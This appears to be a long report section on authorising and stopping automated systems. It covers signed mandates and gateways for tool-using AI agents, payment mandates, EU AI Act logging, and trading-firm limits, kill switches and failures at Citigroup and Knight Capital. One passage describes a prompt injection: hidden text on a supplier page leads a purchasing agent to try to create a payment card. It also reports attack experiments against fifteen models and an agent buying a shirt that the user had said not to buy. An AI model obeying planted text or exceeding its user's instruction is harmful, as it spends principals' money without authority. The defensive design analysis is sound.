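Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, sets out a detailed design for signed mandates. The paper, from August 2026, concerns software agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. A mandate in this design has eight parts:

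- an identifier;
- the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agent acts;
- the agent, identified by its cryptographic keys, its installation and its model version;
- the scope, which is a list of grants;
- conditions, such as permitted hours or a declared purpose;
- a period of validity;
- rules for passing authority on to other agents;
- the principal's signature over all the other parts.

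Because the mandate names the model version, a company that upgrades its agent's language model would presumably have to sign a new one.

Each grant covers one tool, or one family of tools. It contains constraints on the tool's parameters, an optional quota and one of three oversight classes. Under *auto*, an action that meets the constraints goes ahead. Under *confirm*, it waits for a person. Under *forbid*, the system refuses it. For the invented purchasing agent, a mandate lasting one month could contain these grants:

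| Tool | Parameter constraints | Class | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search catalogue | None | auto | None |
| Pay | Up to $40, approved supplier | auto | $600 |
| Pay | Over $40 and up to $100, approved supplier | confirm | $400 |
| Create card | None | forbid | None |

The agent has no direct connection to its tools. Every call goes through a proxy, an intermediate server, and the tools accept connections only from that proxy. When a call arrives, the system takes these steps:

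1. It verifies the signatures.
2. It checks that the mandate is still valid and that its conditions hold.
3. It looks for a grant that covers the tool, whose constraints the call satisfies and whose quota is not used up.
4. If it finds such a grant in the auto class, it lets the call through. If it finds one only in the confirm class, it holds the call and shows a person the proposed action next to the clause that requires confirmation.
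5. In every other case it refuses.

A $35 toner cartridge from an approved supplier therefore goes through, while a $90 chair waits for a person to approve it. The system refuses the same cartridge from an unknown supplier because no grant covers it. Under this rule, called denial by default, the system also refuses if the mandate is missing or expired, the signature is bad, or the tool is unknown. A trading system built this way would not let an 80,000-share order through merely because someone had deleted the limit.

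Because actions are denied by default, a forbid grant mainly records that the principal considered an action and ruled it out. The agent could not create a card even if the last row of the table were missing. A forbid grant also does not cancel a broader auto grant. Racioppi's formula permits a call if any auto grant covers it, so a company that allowed all payments up to $100 automatically and then added a confirm grant for payments over $40 would never be asked to confirm a payment of $100 or less. The grants must not overlap, which is why the automatic one in the table stops at $40. Each quota belongs to a single grant, so the two payment quotas must add up to the $1,000 that the approver intended.

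The constraints are deliberately simple. They can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range, a particular prefix on a validated identifier, or the presence or absence of a parameter. No language model takes part in the decision, and an auditor should be able to explain each check in one line. This simplicity means that the constraints cannot express some limits. A range can express "at most 8,000 shares", but apparently not a price collar of 5% either side of a moving market price. Racioppi plans to count how many of the permissions that pilot users need cannot be expressed with these constraints.

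An agent may pass on part of its authority by issuing a sub-mandate to another agent, if the principal allows it. A sub-mandate can only narrow the authority it passes on. The purchasing agent could let a second agent buy paper from one approved supplier for up to $30 per purchase until Friday. It could not add a supplier, extend the grant beyond the month or turn a confirm grant into an auto grant. Before accepting a call from the second agent, the system verifies every signature and every narrowing step back to the principal. How quotas should work under delegation is still an open design question. If the purchasing agent gave five other agents a $600 quota each, every sub-mandate would be within the original grant, but together they would allow $3,000 of spending.

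A Mandato mandate covers much of the approval record, including the approver, the value, the expiry and the scope. It has no field for the evidence the approver saw, the reason for the value, the old value or a fallback limit. When the mandate expires, the limit effectively falls to zero. A firm would have to keep the missing information in another document that cites the mandate's identifier.

Racioppi reports no empirical results and says the system is under construction, but commits to measuring, among other things, the delay that the checks add, the share of calls that are logged, and how often people abandon a request for confirmation. The abandonment rate may matter most, because a confirm class achieves little if employees click through it. Racioppi also models the mandate on an Italian civil-law contract under which one person acts for another, but concedes that courts have not settled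 whether a signed file counts as such a contract.

### Tying each action to a person's message

A mandate may be weeks old by the time an agent uses it. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, July 2026) presents aiAuthZ, a gateway that instead ties every tool call to the latest verified message from a human user. The gateway runs on a different machine from the agent.

The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, a digital fingerprint of the message, a single-use random number and the time. The gateway rejects any message it has already received, and any whose time is off by more than a set limit (five minutes by default). A verified message becomes the session's active message for a limited period, and the agent must include that message's identifier in every tool call. The gateway then looks up who sent the message and checks that the person's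 role permits the tool, the parameters are within bounds and the calls are not coming too fast.

Suppose a supplier's web page contains hidden text telling the purchasing agent that the owner has approved a new payment card. The agent treats this as true and tries to create one. Mandato blocks the call because the mandate forbids new cards. In aiAuthZ, the outcome depends on who sent the last verified message. The gateway blocks the call if the sender was an ordinary employee, but allows it if the sender was the owner and the owner's role permits new cards, even though the owner asked only for toner.

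Unlike Racioppi, Kodathala reports experiments. Fifteen language models each faced eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each. Among the models that completed the full set, the share of scenarios in which a model refused in all five runs ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. However, the gateway's rules reserved the necessary tools for owners and the experiment treated every caller as a non-owner, so the gateway was bound to refuse, as Kodathala acknowledges.

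A more informative comparison used nine cases from an earlier study of agent failures. The full system blocked all nine, while rules that checked only the tool and its parameters blocked four. The other five involved impostors using tools that the real owner might legitimately use, so a rule that ignored identity had to allow both or block both. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler design for the comparison instead of running the original software.

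In a separate test on banking tasks, the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. In runs without an attack, task completion fell from 100% to 80%. The attacks in that test had also failed without the gateway.

The gateway also has to be the agent's only route to its tools. When Kodathala left the built-in tools switched on in two agent products, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway.

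aiAuthZ's signatures are weaker proof of approval than Mandato's. In aiAuthZ, the user and the gateway share a secret key, so whoever runs the gateway could have produced the user's signature. Mandato uses public-key signatures, which the gateway can check but not create. aiAuthZ is also unsuited to programs that run for long periods without people, such as the trading program, which sends two orders a second and receives no messages from anyone. The aiAuthZ gateway lets a designated system identity sign messages, but then the action isn't based on a recent human decision.

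The larger gap is that the gateway verifies who sent a message but does not compare the message with the action. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer sees a valid access token, which the user may have authorised weeks earlier, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. If the user has permission to make purchases, the order would also pass aiAuthZ, because the message the agent quotes is genuine, even though it forbade the purchase.

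Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into structured limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, the agent could search for up to 15 minutes but could not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these structured limits before the agent starts each task.

### Signed mandates in payments

AP2, a protocol from Google for purchases by agents, uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, containing the user's constraints, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

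A closed payment mandate names the payee, the amount, the currency and the payment method. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different basket. AP2's *Payment Mandate* documentation, which defines these fields, includes an example in which an open mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant for an hour. The agent signs a closed mandate for $199 thirteen seconds after the open mandate is created.

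The purchasing agent's limits translate fairly easily into an AP2 mandate. The $100 cap becomes an amount range, the approved suppliers become a list of allowed payees, and a recurrence constraint lets the agent use the mandate more than once. The $1,000 monthly cap becomes a budget, but an AP2 budget covers the whole life of the mandate, so the company would need to issue a new mandate every month.

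The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The definition of a budget does not specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. One program could read that as $1,000 and another as $10, and a budget of 100,000 cents could be read as $100,000. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the number, but the enforcement point must also use the unit the approver intended.

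Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandates itself, so the user has to check and approve them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. Either the user or a trusted agent provider can sign an open mandate. If the provider signs, anyone relying on the mandate is trusting the provider's word that the user agreed. AP2 describes how to use the mandates and their receipts as evidence in a dispute, but does not specify who must keep them or for how long.

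There is little evidence that ordinary customers' payments use AP2 mandates yet. In May 2026, Google promised in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* to bring AP2 to its products "in the coming months", starting with its agent Gemini Spark. Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's guide and not a strong source, still rated adoption as "early pilots" on 28 July. Google has handed over the protocol, as it announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in and proving identity, is using it as a starting point for specifications on purchases by agents.

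Mastercard has gone further with Verifiable Intent, a related technology that it developed with Google to record what a customer authorised. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee under instructions the customer had given in advance. The payment used Verifiable Intent, which can also work without AP2, so the purchase does not show that AP2 mandates are in use. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how a user's consent is expressed and passed on, while Verifiable Intent lets other companies verify it. Mastercard has also completed a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business, much like the invented purchasing agent.

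### The EU AI Act and event logs

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires a different kind of record. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively, which includes interrupting or overriding it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

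These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

An event log can be complete without identifying who approved a limit. It might show that the enforcement point accepted an order for 8,000 shares at 10:14 and refused one for 9,000 a minute later. An investigator could work out that the limit was between the two, but not who chose it, on what evidence or until when. If the log also recorded the change of limit, it would probably name Nair, who typed in the number, but not Holt. The duty to assign oversight comes closer to identifying the approver because it puts particular people in charge, but it does not record that they approved the system's limits. Racioppi argues that a signed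 mandate would fill the gap because it shows who decided that a type of action could run without supervision.

ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. The duty to record who approved a material change to the trading program comes from the trading rules, which apply whether or not the program uses AI.

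The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, addresses delegated authority more directly. It would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the national standards institute, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. As Luitel points out, the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies. Even if the retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider in the shirt dispute each produced accurate records, the user might still be unable to show that the purchase broke the instruction.

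## Warnings, overrides and temporary increases

The invented trading program has a limit of 8,000 shares an order, so the enforcement point rejects an order for 9,000. Tom Reyes, the trader, may have a good reason to send it anyway. The type of block determines whether he can.

### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA expects every firm that trades by algorithm to have hard blocks, and strongly recommends soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a set price, value or volume. The trader cannot override it, and a colleague's consent does not change this unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limits that trigger the block. A block that Reyes or the head of his desk can click past is not a hard block under this definition.

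A soft block gives a warning at a lower threshold, which the firm might set at 7,000 shares. An order for 7,500 would then wait until Reyes confirmed it, while the order for 9,000 would still be blocked. The largest justified order in testing was for 6,200 shares, so warnings should be rare, which makes Reyes more likely to read them.

Firms may let traders set soft-block thresholds if they train them to do so, though ESMA prefers risk and compliance staff to take part. Warnings should also go to the people who monitor trading in real time, and several in quick succession should prompt them to look for unusual activity. Although one order for 7,500 shares may be ordinary, twenty in a minute probably mean that something is wrong, even if someone is confirming each one.

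Reyes can still ask for the exception that RTS 6 allows for a single blocked order, but he has no part in deciding whether to grant it. ESMA expects firms to have a written procedure for such cases, including what staff should do when the same block keeps stopping orders.

### Parent and child orders

Reyes could also try splitting his 9,000 shares into two orders of 4,500, each of which would pass. ESMA holds that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by slicing an order. The purchasing agent could evade its $100 cap in the same way, by buying a $240 set of shelves as three $80 parts.

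Algorithms routinely slice a large order, called the parent, into smaller child orders to avoid moving the price. One common method, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), sizes each child order by how much of the stock usually trades at that time of day. ESMA expects firms to limit both the parent and its children, and to keep a running total so that the children cannot add up to more than the parent. The parent limit must be higher than the child limit, because otherwise the algorithm could never break up an order larger than the child limit.

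Suppose the firm allows 60,000 shares for a parent order and 8,000 for a child, and Reyes wants to sell 40,000 shares in pieces of 2,000. If he types 400,000 by mistake, every piece passes the child limit, and the program's $5 million daily total would stop the selling only after 100,000 shares. The parent limit blocks the order before the first piece goes out. If he types 40,000 correctly but the program gets stuck in a loop, the check on the running total blocks the twenty-first piece because it would take the total past 40,000.

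A parent limit does not catch two separate orders that Reyes enters by hand, because neither belongs to a parent order. To catch them, the firm would need a limit on the total for each trader and stock over a period. This would be one of the controls on exposure to individual traders and instruments that Article 15 of RTS 6 calls for where appropriate.

Firms also need working checks on child orders. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London-based broker reports that after staff asked for the removal of a parent-order check that another system already performed, a software bug also switched off the check for duplicate child orders. Nobody noticed for four months. In May 2021, the firm's order router began sending about 600 orders a second in one stock. It had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff cancelled the parent order, and the exchange had spotted the problem before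 Citigroup did.

Splitting an order can also separate it from the trade that offsets its risk. In May 2018, Citigroup was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price for a client. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no limit on price, but did not notice that the sale had been rejected until the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

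### The Citigroup case

On 2 May 2022, the same firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,700 a unit, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

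A data fault then hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was unavailable and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 alerts, with 18 lines visible at a time. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could either override all the soft warnings together or cancel the whole basket, and overrode them without scrolling down. The alert from a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing market data, it stated only that the total could not be found. A second pop-up then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

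| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks refused | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader confirmed | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejected, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained available to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

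The algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion after 14 minutes. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the drop.

The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, when a risk report showed a large and growing bet against European shares. Cancelling all the orders took several attempts and was not finished until 09:10. Citigroup lost $48 million. Firms need a kill function to cancel orders in such cases.

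None of the staff monitoring the trades had warned the trader. The team that normally did so was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. Another team's system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The firm did not dispute the FCA's findings. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

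### The missing limit on the total

The FCA counts two types of hard block, while the PRA counts the 65 alerts they produced, out of 711 alerts in total. One type refused any order worth more than $2 billion, and the other refused any order for more than 200 million shares. Together they stopped 58 orders, seven fewer than the number of alerts. Neither notice explains the difference, but the simplest explanation is that seven orders broke both limits and produced two alerts each.

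The desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The $2 billion limit applied to each order separately, so 349 orders could have added up to almost $700 billion without triggering it. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total since 2013, and by May 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk's basket was 111 times that size, so the same block would have stopped all of it.

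Another existing limit would have stopped the whole basket if Citigroup had applied it more widely. The order system had a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume for orders going straight to an exchange, but only a soft block, at 30%, for orders going through the algorithm. The PRA criticised the firm for testing each system on its own without following a trade through all of them. Sending an implausibly large basket through a test version of the full chain would probably have exposed both gaps.

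Within two weeks, Citigroup had added the two hard blocks and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower limit alone would allow 349 orders to total $87 billion, so the block on the total is still essential.

Even that block would allow a large mistake. If a trader who wanted to sell $500,000 of shares typed that figure into the units field, the basket would be worth about $3.8 billion, just under the $4 billion limit. Unless some of its orders were large enough to trigger another hard block, only the soft blocks could stop it.

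### Designing a warning that people read

Citigroup had reason to doubt its soft blocks before 2022. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate in two of its European systems, one of which later handled the $444 billion basket. That November, according to the PRA, a trader dismissed a price warning, which led to a minor loss. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of data and pricing problems. People get used to warnings that are usually wrong, and researchers have also studied this habit in users who approve the actions of coding agents.

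The 2022 pop-up required one decision about hundreds of different warnings, including hard blocks, which left the trader nothing to decide. Splitting it into 711 separate prompts would have been no better. The trader needed to decide whether to send the basket, so a single prompt should have presented that choice, with the details underneath. The firm could also have held the whole basket as soon as a hard block stopped part of it, because if 58 orders were too big even for a $2 billion limit, the other 291 were probably wrong too.

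The prompt should begin with the basket's total value. A first line reading "$444 billion, 4,440 times the warning level" would have been much harder to miss than an error message at the bottom of a list. If the system cannot calculate the total, it should reject the basket until it can.

Showing the total is not enough, though, since the trader also clicked OK on $196 billion. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. The choice of detail matters, because a trader who had typed 58 million into the units field might well have typed it there again, and the two entries would have matched. If the software had asked for the value in dollars, the trader would have typed 58 million, and the software could have compared this with $444 billion and refused the override. Ideally the trader takes the figure from the original plan for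 the trade instead of copying it from the screen. Even copying helps somewhat, because it is difficult to type 444,000,000,000 without noticing its size.

A second person should also have to confirm orders above a set size. That person should compare the order with the plan for the trade, because a colleague looking at the same faulty field might have been reassured by the same wrong number. A second check takes time, and few people may be available to do it on a bank holiday, so the threshold should be high enough that requests are unusual.

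FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, describes a further check in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*. When an order triggers a soft block, staff follow written steps and record their reasons if they release it. A supervisor then separately reviews those reasons, and the firm uses the results when it assesses its controls. The review comes too late to recall a bad order, but it can reveal recurring problems. For example, if traders have released all 300 blocked orders, either the threshold is too low or nobody is reading the warnings.

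### Raising a limit for an afternoon

A temporary increase needs approval as a change to the limit, even if it lasts only a few hours. If Reyes wants to send just one large order, he should ask for an exception instead.

Suppose that on Friday 20 November 2026, index funds are due to adjust their holdings, and Reyes expects trading in the stock to triple to 1.2 million shares. The program may then have good reason to send several orders of up to 12,000 shares, or 1% of the day's volume. The firm could handle the increase in four steps:

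1. **Request.** At 11:00, Reyes asks to raise the limit for this program and stock from 8,000 to 12,000 shares, from noon until 16:00 New York time. He also asks to raise the maximum order value from $400,000 to $600,000, because that limit would otherwise refuse 12,000 shares at $50.
2. **Reason.** He attaches the notice of the index change and the trading volumes from similar days. "Busy afternoon" would not be enough, because the approver could not check it.
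3. **Independent approval.** Anna Holt, who approved the original limit, may approve orders only up to $500,000. The request therefore goes to the chief risk officer, Ruth Pell, who consults compliance. She sees that volume is already well above normal and approves the increase.
4. **Automatic reversion.** The enforcement point reads the end time together with the limit, and accepts orders above 8,000 shares only until 16:00.

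The approval record now includes version 3 of ORD-17, which has a fallback limit of 8,000 shares. The daily total stays at $5 million, so a malfunctioning program could still sell no more than 96,000 shares at $50, but it could do so with eight orders in three and a half seconds instead of twelve in five and a half. If Reyes had asked to raise the daily total too, Pell would have had to consider a larger possible loss as well as a faster one.

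The enforcement point should check the time whenever an order arrives and stop applying the temporary limit of 12,000 at 16:00. This works provided its clock is right. If the reversion depended instead on somebody remembering it, or on a separate program resetting the number, the limit would stay at 12,000 if the person forgot or the program failed.

The software also has to revert to the right limit. If Holt revokes the underlying 8,000-share limit at 15:00, the program should drop to 500 shares at once and should not return to 8,000 an hour later. Lowering a limit does not cancel orders that have already been accepted. If an increase ends at noon, an order for 12,000 shares accepted at 11:59 may stay in the market until somebody cancels it.

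An extension needs a new request with its own reason. If Reyes asks for the same increase every Friday, the firm should review the 8,000-share limit itself.

### Increases without approval, reasons or an end

In its 2026 findings, FINRA criticises firms for inadequate procedures for changing credit and capital thresholds during the trading day. Some firms did not require or obtain approval before a change. Others did not document the justification, or did not ensure that temporary changes reverted to their earlier values. FINRA does not state how many firms had each problem. These findings cover limits on a firm's or customer's total exposure, but the same failures can undermine a limit on order size.

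Citigroup's policy required committee approval for changes to the maximum trade value in a system that quotes prices for derivatives. According to the PRA, traders changed this value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without that approval, and did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the system let traders make them as easily as the other changes. If the software had refused unapproved changes, the traders would have learned of the policy on their first attempt.

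Without a recorded reason, it is harder to decide later whether the higher limit is still necessary. If the record for 20 November lists the index change as the reason, anybody can see that the reason no longer applies on Monday.

One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic unsettled markets, a trading desk raised the threshold to 15%. It was still 15% during the mistaken sale of May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders, and nobody reviewed it until afterwards. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

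Neither regulator reports that the desk meant the change to be temporary. It may have been a sensible response to the markets of March 2020, but because it had no end date, nobody had to decide whether it still made sense. If the approval had expired every three months, someone would have had to decide eight times before May 2022.

FINRA's list of effective practices includes training traders to request temporary increases and reviewing the automated controls that reverse them. For the invented limit, the firm could switch off the exchange connection, send a test order for 9,000 shares to the enforcement point just after 16:00, and check that the enforcement point rejects it.

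## Stopping the system and approving its restart

A limit blocks orders but leaves the program running, so a faulty program can keep sending them. A person or other software then has to stop the program, and somebody has to decide when it may trade again.

### Four kinds of stop

| Stop | What triggers it | Orders already in the market | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | The action breaches a limit | Stay | Nobody needs to, because the next order gets its own check |
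| Pausing one program | An automatic throttle, or a person watching the program | Stay until somebody cancels them | After a throttle, a designated member of staff |
| Firm-wide kill function | A person's decision | The firm cancels them | Whoever the firm's policy names |
| Circuit breaker | A price move past a set threshold | Often stay, depending on the exchange's rules | The exchange, once the set time has passed |

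According to ESMA, an alert from real-time monitoring may lead a firm to stop using an algorithm for one stock, one market or one client, or to switch it off completely. The narrowest stop that contains the fault usually does the least damage, but to choose it the firm has to know which algorithm is at fault. Article 12 of RTS 6 therefore requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind every order it has sent.

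A person can pause a program only after noticing the problem. The European Commission requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. In those five seconds, the hypothetical trading program can send eleven full-size orders worth a total of $4.4 million before anyone has read the alert.

Article 12 also requires a kill function. In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel all its orders that have not yet traded, or any selection of them, on some or all of the venues it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer on whether this must be a single button, allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all the orders, or any subset of them, at once.

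Read literally, Article 12 requires a kill function only to cancel orders. A kill function also needs to stop the program, which could otherwise replace those orders half a second later. Article 14 adds requirements for arrangements to shut down the program and a policy on using the kill function. FIA describes a kill switch that both cancels orders and stops the program.

FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to operate the switch, and that it may be separate from the trading software. A separate switch is safer because a frozen program may be unable to cancel its own orders. If the firm's whole network fails, the only automatic protection left may be cancel-on-disconnect, a service in which the exchange cancels a firm's waiting orders when the connection between them drops. When a broker uses a kill switch on a customer, the customer should not be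 able to override it.

Under RTS 6, compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does. The firm must also test every year that its controls can withstand twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. This matters for the kill function because a malfunctioning program may overload the same systems that have to carry the cancellations.

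Rules in the FCA's handbook require trading venues to have similar powers. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders and suspend a member's or trader's access. It may suspend access on its own initiative or at the request of, among others, the member or the regulator. A person decides to take each of these steps, whereas a circuit breaker operates automatically.

### Circuit breakers

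American exchanges share a set of market-wide circuit breakers, which appear in New York Stock Exchange Rule 7.12. They compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its closing level on the previous day:

- A fall of 7% halts trading in all listed shares for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies after 15:25 New York time. In March 2020, the 7% threshold halted the market four times.

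A separate mechanism, called limit up-limit down, covers individual stocks. Software calculates a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and trades are allowed only within it. The band for stocks above $3 extends 5% either side of the average if they are in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and 10% for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and some bands double in width in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

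Suppose the invented stock is outside both indices and has averaged $50. It can trade between $45 and $55. If a runaway program drives the lowest offer down to $45, and buyers do not take all the offers at that price within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for at least five minutes.

Software halts trading when prices fall past thresholds that the exchanges proposed and the SEC approved, so nobody approves each halt. A committee would struggle to reach a decision while prices were collapsing, and people who stood to gain or lose would lobby its members. But the software applies the same threshold whether prices are falling because of a software fault or because of terrible news. FIA advises exchanges to interrupt trading sparingly, since markets often absorb new information through sharp price moves. It also recommends reviewing the thresholds regularly, including how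 often they are triggered.

A circuit breaker is a poor substitute for stopping the faulty program, because the program can trade every other stock during the five-minute pause and may start trading the paused stock again afterwards. RTS 6 therefore requires a firm's monitoring systems to raise an alert when its algorithms trigger a venue's circuit breaker.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's faulty order router kept trading for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while its staff looked for the problem. According to the SEC's order, the fault came from an incomplete installation of new code. Knight had written the code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which began that day. It installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

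The missed server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped this function when an order was complete, and had not tested the function afterwards. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. Orders with that setting went through correctly on seven servers, but on the eighth they started the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

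Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that combined positions from several sources, including trades the system could not match to a customer's order. Because the sources were mixed, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so staff had to know it already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

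Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was installed correctly, and the old function then began running on those servers too.

By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

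A kill function would have let Knight stop the router before anyone understood the fault, but somebody would still have had to decide to use it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, counting both purchases and sales. At that rate, a decision ten minutes after the opening would have left Knight with roughly $1.5 billion in positions, because a kill function does not reverse trades already made.

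An aggregate limit would have worked even if no one had noticed the problem. If Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to the router, it would have blocked further orders after about one second at the average pace. The pace was probably slower at first, with only one faulty server, but even at an eighth of the average, the limit would have blocked orders within seven seconds. A $100 million limit would have taken about 40 seconds at the average pace. Knight already used this kind of control in one of its trading groups, which had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

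FIA suggests that a kill switch may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate limits. The Knight case supports putting the limits first, but it is also a reason to keep the switch, because a firm can wrongly believe that its limits are adequate. Knight's 2011 compliance review had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, even though an important limit was missing.

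### Stopping too early or too late

With hindsight, Knight should have stopped the router at 8:01. At the time, staff would have been halting a system that handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares because of some obscure emails. Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that the fault is real, the loss *L* that stopping would prevent, and the cost *F* of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice on average when

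*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

The loss was about $460 million. If stopping the router for the morning would have cost $5 million in lost business (an invented figure), stopping was worthwhile once the chance of a serious fault exceeded about 1%. But a firm that always stopped at that threshold would halt its main router unnecessarily about 90 times for every real fault it caught. After the first dozen false alarms, staff would probably start ignoring the alerts.

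Letting staff pause one part of a system makes a stop cheaper, which helps with both problems and makes it reasonable to act on weak evidence. Knight could have held back only the orders that triggered the fault, those for the new exchange programme. If that had cost $50,000, it would have been worthwhile even if the probability of a fault was only about one in 9,000, and a false alarm would hardly have mattered.

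The formula includes only lost business as the cost of stopping, but a stop at the wrong moment can also create a new risk. Suppose a firm's program buys $400,000 of shares in one oil company and sells $400,000 of shares in another, so that the firm loses little if oil shares fall. If somebody uses the kill function between the two trades, the firm holds only the shares it bought, and a 5% fall in their price costs it $20,000. Citigroup lost far more when only one half of an offsetting trade went through.

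Some kill switches address this by still accepting orders that reduce risk. That works if the software has an accurate record of the firm's position, but the fault may have corrupted that record. FIA also recommends that cancel-on-disconnect be optional, because cancelling orders can add to a firm's risk, for example when a waiting order is there to limit a loss.

European rules require a firm to be able to shut a program down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the program's outstanding orders and positions. In practice, somebody has to take these over. For the oil shares, a trader would decide whether to complete the missing sale or reverse the purchase.

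Stopping a purchasing agent can also leave work half finished. If the agent has paid for a chair but not yet recorded the payment, it may buy the chair again when it restarts. Whoever restarts the agent should first compare its records with the card statement and the supplier's orders.

### Approving the restart

A restart after a suspected fault should count as a new authorisation. The original approver relied on tests that indicated the program worked, and the suspected fault casts doubt on those tests.

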